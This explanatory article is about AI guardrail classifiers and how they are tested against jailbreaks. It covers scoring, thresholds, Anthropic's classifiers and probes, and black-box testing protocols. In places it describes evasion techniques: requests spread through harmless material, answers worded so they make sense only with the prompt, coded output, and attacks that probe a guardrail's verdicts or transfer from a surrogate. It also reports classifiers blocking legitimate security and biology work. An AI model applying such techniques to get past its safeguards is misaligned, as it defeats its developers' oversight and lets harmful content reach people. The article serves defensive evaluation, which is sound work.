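# Guardrail models against jailbreaks: testing them when the attacker cannot see the classifier

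## What are guardrail models, jailbreaks and black-box tests?

A guardrail model is a classifier that sits outside a language model and screens its input, its output, or both. When a text breaks a written policy, the surrounding software withholds it. The language model that answers the user is called the target model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more broadly, as any algorithm that takes in a model's input, output, or both and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. This definition would include a hand-written set of rules. The guardrails that AI companies now put around their most capable systems are mostly learned classifiers, many of which are language models themselves.

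Developers also train the target model to refuse some requests. For example, an assistant that explains how vaccines work should refuse to help anyone make a virus deadlier. This training does not always work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts meant to get around refusal training and obtain harmful help. A jailbreak can be a single message or a long conversation that gradually approaches the forbidden subject.

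Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reserve the term "universal jailbreak" for a prompting strategy that reliably draws detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in some domain, such as chemical weapons. They reason that an amateur needs help at many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is not much use. Testing for a universal jailbreak requires a number in place of "vast majority". The bounty programme that these Anthropic researchers ran required answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

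Companies both train the target model to resist jailbreaks and add a guardrail, but a developer can replace the guardrail without changing the target model's weights. This helped Anthropic in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards were supposed to keep it from looking for. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the model was back within three weeks. Anthropic judged the bypass minor and acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless coding work than the old one.

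Guardrail models grew out of content moderation. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described OpenAI's classifiers for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a small language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, argued that the older moderation tools made poor guardrails, partly because each enforced one fixed policy and partly because none distinguished users' questions from an AI system's answers. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI gives the harmful advice to steal one from a zoo.

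### The path of a request

Sharma and colleagues put one guardrail on the input to Anthropic's Claude models and another on the output.

A student asks what makes a household cleaner corrosive. The input guardrail scores the prompt from 0 to 1, where a higher score means it is more likely to be harmful. This prompt scores, say, 0.02. The system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold, and 0.02 is far below it, so the prompt goes on to the target model. While the target model writes its answer, the output guardrail scores the text so far. Those scores stay low too, so the student reads an ordinary reply. In Sharma and colleagues' system, all this checking adds about 23.7% more computation.

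A user might ask how to purify a restricted chemical. If the user asks plainly, the question scores high, and the software stops it before the target model writes anything and shows a block message. If the user rewrites the question as a jailbreak, it may score low and get through. The target model may still refuse. If it complies, the output guardrail can still catch the answer, because a useful answer has to contain the chemistry, however innocent the prompt looked. An attacker might try to have the answer written in a code that the output guardrail cannot follow, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input guardrail to block prompts that set up coded communication.

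Their output guardrail produces a new score at every token (a word or a piece of one), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. Text already on the screen stays there, so the software that cuts the answer off matters as well as the classifier. One entry in the bounty programme looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The team then found that the output guardrail had correctly flagged the answer, but a software fault had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, including harmful text.

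Commercial systems vary this outline. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. Anthropic's checks on its Opus 5 models cover everything the target model reads, including files and web search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a check. With the models described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the target model while it is generating and can stop an unsafe answer partway. The classifiers in these systems also differ a lot in how they compute their scores.

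### A block is not a refusal

A guardrail's block and a target model's refusal can look identical from the outside. In a refusal, the target model processes the request and generates text declining it, perhaps with an explanation or an offer of something safer. A block comes from the software around the target model, and the target model may never have received the request. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of jailbreak guardrails, says that a block usually replaces the target model's output with a stock apology such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that", which a target model trained to refuse might easily have produced itself.

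Some companies show whether a classifier blocked a request or the model itself refused. According to *Safety settings*, Google's developer interface returns an error, without the blocked content, when a prompt or answer is blocked. Anthropic's chat products show a notice and, for many topics, pass the request to a less capable model, whose name then appears on the reply. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers who use Anthropic's models through code receive the same stop reason, "refusal", for a classifier block and for the target model's own refusal, and that a separate field names the policy area of the classifier that fired. Anthropic's current documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes an empty value in that field as normal for refusals that fit no named category.

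A tester who sends a hundred jailbreaks and gets a hundred refusals has learned that the system as a whole resisted them, but may have learned nothing about the guardrail, because the target model could have refused every one on its own. Published refusal rates can also be misread. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the target model's training, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as a measure of the classifiers that OpenAI also runs.

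The clean way to separate the guardrail's effect from the model's own refusals is to run the same attacks with and without the guardrail. In an automated evaluation by Sharma and colleagues, the target model alone refused 14% of the jailbreak attempts, and the guarded system refused more than 95%, so most of the protection against those attacks came from the guardrails. Outside testers usually cannot make this comparison because they cannot turn the guardrail off.

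### Counting hits and misses

Research on guardrails often uses three rates that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end with the attacker getting the harmful content. The bypass rate is the share of attempts that the guardrail fails to flag, whatever the target model does next. Wang and colleagues call this the pass guardrail rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. The counts below are invented and describe one guardrail that screens only prompts, run on the same traffic at two thresholds.

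| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Guardrail blocks the attempt | 150 | 120 |
| Guardrail misses it, target model refuses | 30 | 48 |
| Guardrail misses it, harmful answer delivered | 20 | 32 |
| **Bypass rate** | 50 of 200 = 25% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| **Attack success rate** | 20 of 200 = 10% | 32 of 200 = 16% |
| Harmless requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
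| Guardrail blocks a harmless request | 100 | 20 |
| **False positive rate** | 1% | 0.2% |

The attack success rate is lower than the bypass rate in both columns because an attack has to get past both the guardrail and the target model. In the left-hand column, 25% of attempts pass the guardrail and the target model answers 40% of those, so 10% of all attempts succeed. With the same guardrail and a target model that refuses nothing, the attack success rate would rise to 25%. Two studies that use different target models can therefore report very different attack success rates for the same guardrail and both be correct.

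Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 spares 80 harmless requests and lets 12 more attacks succeed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. At the lower threshold it blocks about 75 attacks and roughly 10,000 harmless requests, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. This is why developers worry about even small false positive rates. Sharma and colleagues reported that their improved classifiers increased refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and they offered the figure as evidence that a company could deploy the system.

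Some companies let customers choose the threshold. Google accepts a separate one for each category of harm, and the default for its recent Gemini models is off. Anthropic sets the threshold itself and, for Fable 5, deliberately set it to catch many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin". In biology the margin was so wide at launch that the classifier blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier on them. A better classifier can in principle block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer harmful ones, whereas changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier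 still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research.

The threshold cannot help with harms that the policy leaves out. *Llama Guard*'s original policy had six categories, and the model should label a request that falls under none of them as safe. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues more generally that such classifiers are limited by their category lists and finite sets of labelled examples, and that gaps are most likely in subtle harms and in languages other than English.

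### Testing without sight of the classifier

In a white-box test the attacker has the guardrail's weights and can compute anything from them, while in a black-box test the attacker sees at most what the system returns. There are several levels of access in between. The US standards institute NIST (2025) recommends analysing white-box attacks mainly because they show how well a system withstands the strongest possible attacker. It calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

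When the system blocks a prompt, it may give details, such as the policy area the prompt was flagged under, or it may return the same apology every time. Companies can also make probing the system expensive. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when the user gets no output, and says it does this to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale.

When a tester develops an attack without seeing the guardrail, a single result reveals little about the classifier. If the attack fails, the guardrail may be good, but the attack may also have been weak, the tester may have given up too soon, or the target model may have refused, leaving the guardrail untested. If the attack succeeds, the system certainly has a hole, but one success doesn't show how wide the hole is or whether it is in the classifier. For example, the hole involving 128 stray tokens in Anthropic's bounty programme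 was outside the classifier.

The answer matters because much of the public evidence about deployed guardrails has this form. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded Claude model for rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the ten-question standard. How much we can learn about the classifier from this result depends on whether those people tried what a determined attacker would try.

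## How does a guardrail model decide what to block?

The classifiers that those 405 people attacked were themselves language models. Sharma and colleagues made them by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that the classifiers were guarding. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, which here was deciding whether a text breaks the policy.

### From a label to a score

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a typical guardrail model. The software combines an instruction, the written policy with its categories of harm, and the conversation into one prompt. The model then generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the category of harm. Since the policy is part of the input, an operator can reword it without retraining the model, but the model may not follow a policy very different from the one in its training data.

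The word on its own is a crude result. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a guardrail only two of them matter. If $z_u$ is the logit for "unsafe" and $z_s$ the logit for "safe", the score is

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

For example, if the model gives "unsafe" a logit of 1.2 and "safe" a logit of 3.4, the score is 0.10. If the two logits were swapped, it would be 0.90. Taking the likelier word is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, which may not suit the traffic. An operator who keeps the score can choose any threshold.

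It is possible to get a usable score without fine-tuning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, instruct an ordinary language model to grade a prompt from 0 to 9, show it a few graded examples, and then ignore the digit it would have written. They take the logits of the ten digit tokens, convert them to probabilities, and compute the average grade. If the model puts half its probability on 2 and half on 8, the grade is 5, where a single written digit would have been one extreme or the other. They do this twice, once for how malicious the prompt is ($s^{+}$) and once for how harmless it is ($s^{-}$), and combine the two:

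$$s = \lambda s^{+} + (1-\lambda)(9 - s^{-})$$

With the default $\lambda$ of 0.5, a model that inconsistently grades the same prompt 6 for malice and 6 for harmlessness produces a score of 4.5, the middle of the scale. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the malice grade can differ from an ideal grade under the policy. The bound assumes that the prompt comes from the range the examples were built to cover, and it includes a term for the model's error. It therefore gives little assurance against jailbreaks, which attackers write to make the model misjudge them.

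When a policy has many overlapping categories, a guardrail that treats "self-harm" and "instructions for self-harm" as unrelated can be undecided about a text that is plainly harmful. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) adds a step that applies explicit logical rules. The system first estimates a probability for each category and for "unsafe" overall. It then considers every combination in which each of these labels is either true or false. Each combination gets a weight equal to the product of the probabilities it implies, multiplied by $e^{w}$ for every rule it satisfies, where $w$ is the importance of the rule. The final probability of "unsafe" is the share of the total weight held by combinations where "unsafe" is true.

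In an invented example, a model gives "self-harm" a probability of 0.9 and "unsafe" only 0.5, and the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has an importance of 1. Of the four possible combinations, only "self-harm but safe" breaks the rule. That combination gets less weight relative to the other three, which raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.70. In Kang and Li's own example, the rules raise it from 0.48 to 0.63, which would be enough to move a text across many thresholds. Each extra category doubles the number of combinations, so Kang and Li also offer a version that sorts the categories into groups and processes one group at a time.

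### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

A score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, since one guardrail may give it to every question about fertiliser and another to almost nothing. Developers therefore run the guardrail over a large set of ordinary conversations and set the threshold at the score that only a chosen fraction exceeds. With 10,000 harmless conversations and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Researchers can also compare guardrails fairly this way, by setting each one to the same false positive rate and counting the attacks it misses.

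*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the system that Sharma's team built. Cunningham's team aimed for 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues had two guardrails and so two thresholds. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding a set of limits. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the guardrails could raise the share of harmless requests refused by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, the limit was 5 points.

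A threshold set for one refusal rate on one collection of requests can give a different rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two systems to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic one refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%. Refusals can also vary by subject. The extra refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured were more noticeable on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a guardrail against chemical weapons, so a chemist may be refused much more often than the average suggests.

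The choice of threshold also affects how impressive the bounty result is. Sharma and colleagues set the bounty prototype for maximum robustness, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate too high for a commercial product. With better training methods, they later built a version with the same policy and a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The figure of 0.38 percentage points comes from a third version, whose policy covers only chemical weapons. The bounty participants attacked only the prototype, so their thousands of hours of failed attacks are evidence about a much stricter system than either usable version.

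### Guardrails that reason first

A guardrail that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" directly must classify even an ambiguous prompt in one step. Some newer guardrails write out their reasoning before giving the label. The simplest way to train one is to give a larger model a prompt and its correct label, have it write a justification, and train the guardrail to imitate that justification. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that this teaches the guardrail to defend a conclusion it already has.

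The guardrail ARBITER is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It writes the most plausible harmless reading of the prompt and the most plausible harmful one, then compares the two. It then chooses between them, labels the prompt, and lists the phrases that count against it. The training software shuffles the order of the two readings so that the model cannot learn to favour whichever comes last.

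Islam and colleagues also changed the training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over all the tokens in the output. If an output has 300 tokens of argument and one token of label, the label gets only 1/301 of the weight, even though it is the only part used to decide whether to block. Islam and colleagues instead average the error separately within the argument, the winner, the label, the cited phrases and the fixed formatting, then add up the averages with a weight on each. This lets the designers choose how much the label counts, regardless of the argument's length.

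On three moderation benchmarks, ARBITER beat the guardrails that Islam and colleagues compared it with. In their survey of earlier work, however, reasoning guardrails did not consistently outperform those that answer directly, and the extra text made every check slower. The written argument may also have little to do with how the model reached its label, so they test whether ARBITER's decision depends on the phrases it cites. A reasoning guardrail can easily run once on a prompt, but it is poorly suited to checking an answer as it is generated word by word.

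### Prompt, answer or both

*SelfGrader* and ARBITER score only the prompt. Stopping an attack at this stage takes the least compute, but the guardrail has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would be harmful. A guardrail that scores only the answer can assess the actual text, but without the prompt for context.

The response "The second one, but use half as much" could be advice about paint, baking powder or poison, so a classifier that receives only the response has no grounds to block it. If the prompt was scattered or oblique, a classifier that receives only the prompt may have no grounds either. Putting one guardrail on each side does not help in such cases. Both can work as designed and still miss the harm, because it lies in the combination of prompt and response, which neither guardrail receives.

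Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this against the older pair of Anthropic classifiers. Some prompts spread a forbidden request through harmless material. Others led the target model to word its answer so that it made sense only when read with the prompt. These attacks also gave the attacker worse answers, because a model performs worse when it has to disguise what it writes. Under two attacks that combined both methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two results worried the team because it suggested that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

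Their remedy, an "exchange classifier", first scores the prompt alone, as before. As the target model writes, it then scores the answer in batches of tokens, in the context of the prompt. It keeps its earlier computation in memory, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The team needed no new training, because the existing input classifier worked well when they let it continue into the answer. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often per attempt as in the older pair of input and output classifiers. However, it took about 50% more compute to run, because it used a larger model on the answers than the old output classifier had.

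### A constitution and a stream of tokens

All of these Anthropic classifiers learn from synthetic data, using the method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2025 as Constitutional Classifiers. The method starts from a "constitution", a document that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is essential because without it a classifier can easily learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

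They generated the training examples from this document. They had a "helpful-only" model, a language model without the usual training to refuse, write requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out the cases where the first one had refused anyway. The team then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model acting as an automated attacker produced more attempts from descriptions of existing techniques. The team also added harmless conversations collected from contractors, and used none from Claude's users.

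The main advantage is that the developer can respond quickly to a policy change by editing the document, generating new examples and retraining. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting all tended to raise the share of attacks caught at a given false positive rate. The weakness is that the examples cover only cases that a person anticipated or a model happened to generate.

Training the output guardrail is harder than training the input guardrail, because it has to judge an unfinished answer. To get a score at every token, Sharma and colleagues added a small component to a language model and trained it with the following loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

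$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer, and $t_{1:T'}$ is its first $T'$ tokens. The label $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, the binary cross-entropy, equals $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so the loss is large for a confident mistake and near zero for a confident correct score. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

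The system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so later in training $p$ is the highest score so far rather than the score at the current token. Using the highest score from the start made training unstable, because the model then learned from only one token in each answer. The team therefore began with the score at each token and shifted gradually to the highest score so far, finishing three quarters of the way through training.

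A remaining difficulty with this formula is that the sum applies the label for the whole answer to every beginning of the answer too. Suppose a reply opens with a paragraph of laboratory safety advice and then gives a dangerous recipe. The classifier is trained to treat the safety advice as harmful too. If the same paragraph also opens a harmless reply, the classifier gets contradictory labels for it.

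### The cascade and the probe

The January 2026 system handles this better, with a design first meant to save money. An exchange classifier runs on every exchange, and nearly all of them are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore first put a smaller classifier, about a third of the price, in front of the expensive one. The smaller classifier cannot block anything and only passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one, so a false alarm leads to a second check that the user never notices. Its threshold for flagging an exchange can therefore be low.

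About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If a full check takes 1 unit of compute, the system uses 0.33 units to screen each exchange and an average of 0.1 units for the second check. Screening accounts for more than three quarters of the total, so the way to save more is to make the first check use almost no compute.

The target model has already done most of the necessary work. As it processes a conversation, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers at every token and in every layer, known as activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds everything up:

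$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

The vector $\psi_t$ contains the concatenated activations from all layers at token $t$, $W$ contains the learned weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the resulting logit to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

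Unlike a separate guardrail model, a probe requires access to the target model's activations, so a business that uses the model through an API cannot add its own. A probe also works with only one target model, because the weights in $W$ do not apply to another model's activations.

A raw probe is jumpy. One odd token in a harmless answer can send its score up, and a single flag is enough to end the reply. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they average the logit over a window of the last $M$ tokens:

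$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left[W^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\right]$$

The probe averages its logits over a window of $M = 16$ tokens. If one token has a logit of 12 and the fifteen before it have −2, the average is about −1.1, and the probe flags nothing. A harmful passage raises the logits of many tokens in a row, which raises the average. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In actual use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens. The probe was never trained with the running average, so there is a small mismatch between training and use.

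The second change deals with the harmless opening of a harmful answer. In place of a plain sum over tokens, the loss is a weighted one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\,\sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The sum begins at $t = M$ so that every score uses a full window. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and the tokens that the probe scores highest get the largest weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. When $\tau$ is close to zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very high, all tokens count equally. The team used $\tau = 1$.

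Consider an exchange with just three smoothed logits, −3, −2 and 4. The probe gives the first two positions low scores and the last a high one. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, and the loss depends on whether the exchange really was harmful:

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

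Equal weights penalize the probe heavily in the harmful case for scoring the opening as harmless, even though the opening was harmless, so training would push those early scores up. Softmax weights give it almost no penalty, because it flagged the text at the right place. In the harmless case the flag was false, and softmax weighting puts nearly all the weight on that one mistake. This matches how the system behaves in use, where one false alarm ruins an answer however well the probe scored everything before it.

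Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked their systems, excluding anyone whose attacks had been used in training. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse when they removed the smoothing, removed the weighting, or used fewer layers. Because the exchanges were a fixed set, the comparison did not test how the probe would perform against someone trying to defeat it. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

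### The final score and what it costs

In the production system, the probe runs on every exchange. When its score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the larger classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, or a probability of about 0.77. A strong score from either one can outweigh a weaker opposing score from the other, so the larger classifier has no veto. The combination works better than either part alone, which the researchers attribute to the probe and classifier making less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do. In the experiments behind this design, they chose the mixing weights that did best on the test data, which normally makes results look better than they are. Equal weights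 did almost as well, so the effect is probably small. The larger classifier never receives exchanges that the probe has passed as harmless, so it cannot catch harmful ones that the probe missed.

To measure the costs, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow deployment", where a system scores requests without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 10,000 requests, then, about 550 get a second check and 5 get blocked. They report these figures for their four systems:

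| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production system needs roughly 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the older pair. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Besides the cascade and the probe, part of the saving comes from a newer, better-optimised second-stage classifier, which by itself would have cut the first cascade's compute to a third.

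Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their rebuilt version of the older design, which is the closest comparison available. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a roughly sevenfold difference, but that figure came from different classifiers with a different policy. The final system refused slightly more requests than the two systems in the middle of the table. The probe's main benefit was to reduce computation, though the final system also had the best record of the four against human attackers. The 0.05% isn't strictly a false positive rate, because it counts every flagged request, including any that deserved it.

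### Designs in the system cards of autumn 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic was using the same basic design against cybersecurity misuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe on the model's activations that screens all traffic. Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, and the system combines the two decisions. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke the policy, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks from automated attackers over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

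The first stage seems to do a slightly different job from the one in the January paper, where the probe looked for harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues contrasted that probe with OpenAI's 2025 systems, in which a quick first classifier checked only whether the subject was, for example, biology. A probe that escalates anything "cyber related" sounds closer to OpenAI's arrangement. The difference affects what an attacker has to hide, because a topic filter should escalate even a well-disguised attack if the subject is recognisable. But it also sends many harmless exchanges to the second stage, which uses more compute.

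OpenAI also monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in external deployment for misalignment, meaning signs that the model itself is doing something it should not. Jailbreaks by users are a separate problem, so testing this monitoring does not measure how well a jailbreak guardrail works, or vice versa.

When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. The classifiers flagged Anthropic's tests of hacking ability so consistently that Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin, though the classifiers block less harmless work than Fable 5's did at launch.

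In the card, Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers do that more often. A security researcher with a legitimate reason to examine a compiled program will therefore be blocked, and the block won't count as a false positive. Similarly, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the August update reduced blocks in biology but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A better classifier would not help those researchers, because the policy excludes their work.

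Anthropic offers one underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

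## How does testing against an unseen guardrail differ from white-box testing?

Outsiders can query most commercial guardrails but cannot inspect them. For example, anyone can send prompts to Claude Fable, but users cannot download the classifiers that screen those prompts. A researcher testing such a guardrail must first decide how much the simulated attacker knows, and this choice can greatly change the results.

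### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the attacker cannot interact with the real guardrail before the final attempt. They develop the attack on a surrogate guardrail and hope it transfers. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and called this the most challenging setting for an attacker. Their example is someone who writes malware to get past a company's detection system but cannot test it against that system first.

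An attacker who can only query the guardrail can send a text and learn whether it was blocked. Some guardrails also return a score. An attacker with the weights can run a private copy as often as they like and compute the score's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would lower the score fastest.

The levels differ most in what a failed attempt teaches the attacker. Say the threshold is 0.8, and an attacker rewords a blocked text in a way that lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.85:

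| Access | What the attacker learns from the rewording |
|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing, because the attacker cannot try it on the real guardrail |
| Verdict | The guardrail still blocks the text |
| Score | The score fell by 0.10, so the rewording helped |
| Weights | The score fell by 0.10, and the gradient suggests what to change next |

An attacker with only the verdict might throw this rewording away, although it was a step in the right direction.

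Researchers don't agree on names for these levels. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack black-box even when the attacker receives scores. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls that gray-box and keeps "black-box" for attackers who see only ordinary inputs and outputs. Checking what the attacker received is safer than relying on the label.

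On a commercial system, an attacker may not be able to tell whether the guardrail blocked a request or the model refused it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) therefore also examine whether the attacker can tell which component stopped a request. When they ran their tests, the interface to Claude Opus 4 disclosed this, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5. Some companies have also offered a moderation classifier as a separate service, which lets an attacker query that component directly.

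A held-out test belongs at the lowest level of access, since nobody queries the held-out guardrail while developing the attack. Attackers cannot see inside a deployed guardrail either, but they do get its verdicts, possibly thousands if nobody stops them. A held-out test can understate the danger to a deployed guardrail because it does not account for attackers revising attacks that fail. Suya and colleagues describe "hybrid" attacks that combine a surrogate with queries, for example by using the real classifier's answers to make the surrogate more like it.

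### The held-out protocol

To run a held-out test, the tester develops an attack against a surrogate guardrail, with any level of access to it, including its weights. The tester then freezes the attack by fixing the prompts, the number of attempts per harmful request, the target model, the held-out guardrail's threshold and the rule for counting a success. Finally, the tester runs the frozen attack once against the held-out guardrail and reports the result, whatever it is.

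That result is hard to interpret without the attack's success rate on the surrogate and the success rate of the same harmful requests sent without an attack. A tester can learn nothing about transfer from an attack that also fails on the surrogate. The rate for plain requests is needed to see how much the attack added. A transferred attack that succeeds 33% of the time has added almost nothing if plain requests already succeed 30% of the time, but it has added a lot if they never succeed.

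If the tester tries a draft attack on the held-out guardrail and then improves it, the simulated attacker has had access to the guardrail's verdicts. The result then belongs at the next level of access, with tests in which the attacker can see verdicts.

Choosing the best result afterwards is a form of peeking that is easier to overlook. Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on 50 requests each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10% on the held-out guardrail. A typical attack will succeed 5 times, but the best of the 20 will succeed about 9 times on average by luck alone, so a tester who reports only that one will report a rate of about 18%. Rerunning that attack on fresh requests would remove the effect of luck, but it would still involve peeking because the tester used the held-out guardrail to choose the attack.

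A held-out guardrail can also be too similar to the one used to develop the attack. ShieldGemma, an open guardrail from Google, is a fine-tuned version of the language model Gemma 2. McKenzie and colleagues built a different guardrail by prompting Gemma 2 itself with a few worked examples. Someone who developed an attack on one of these and measured it on the other would be testing two versions of the same base model. Guardrails trained on the same data raise a similar problem, since they may have learned the same mistakes. Suya and colleagues point out that the success of a transferred attack depends on how alike the two classifiers are. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports what the guardrails have in common.

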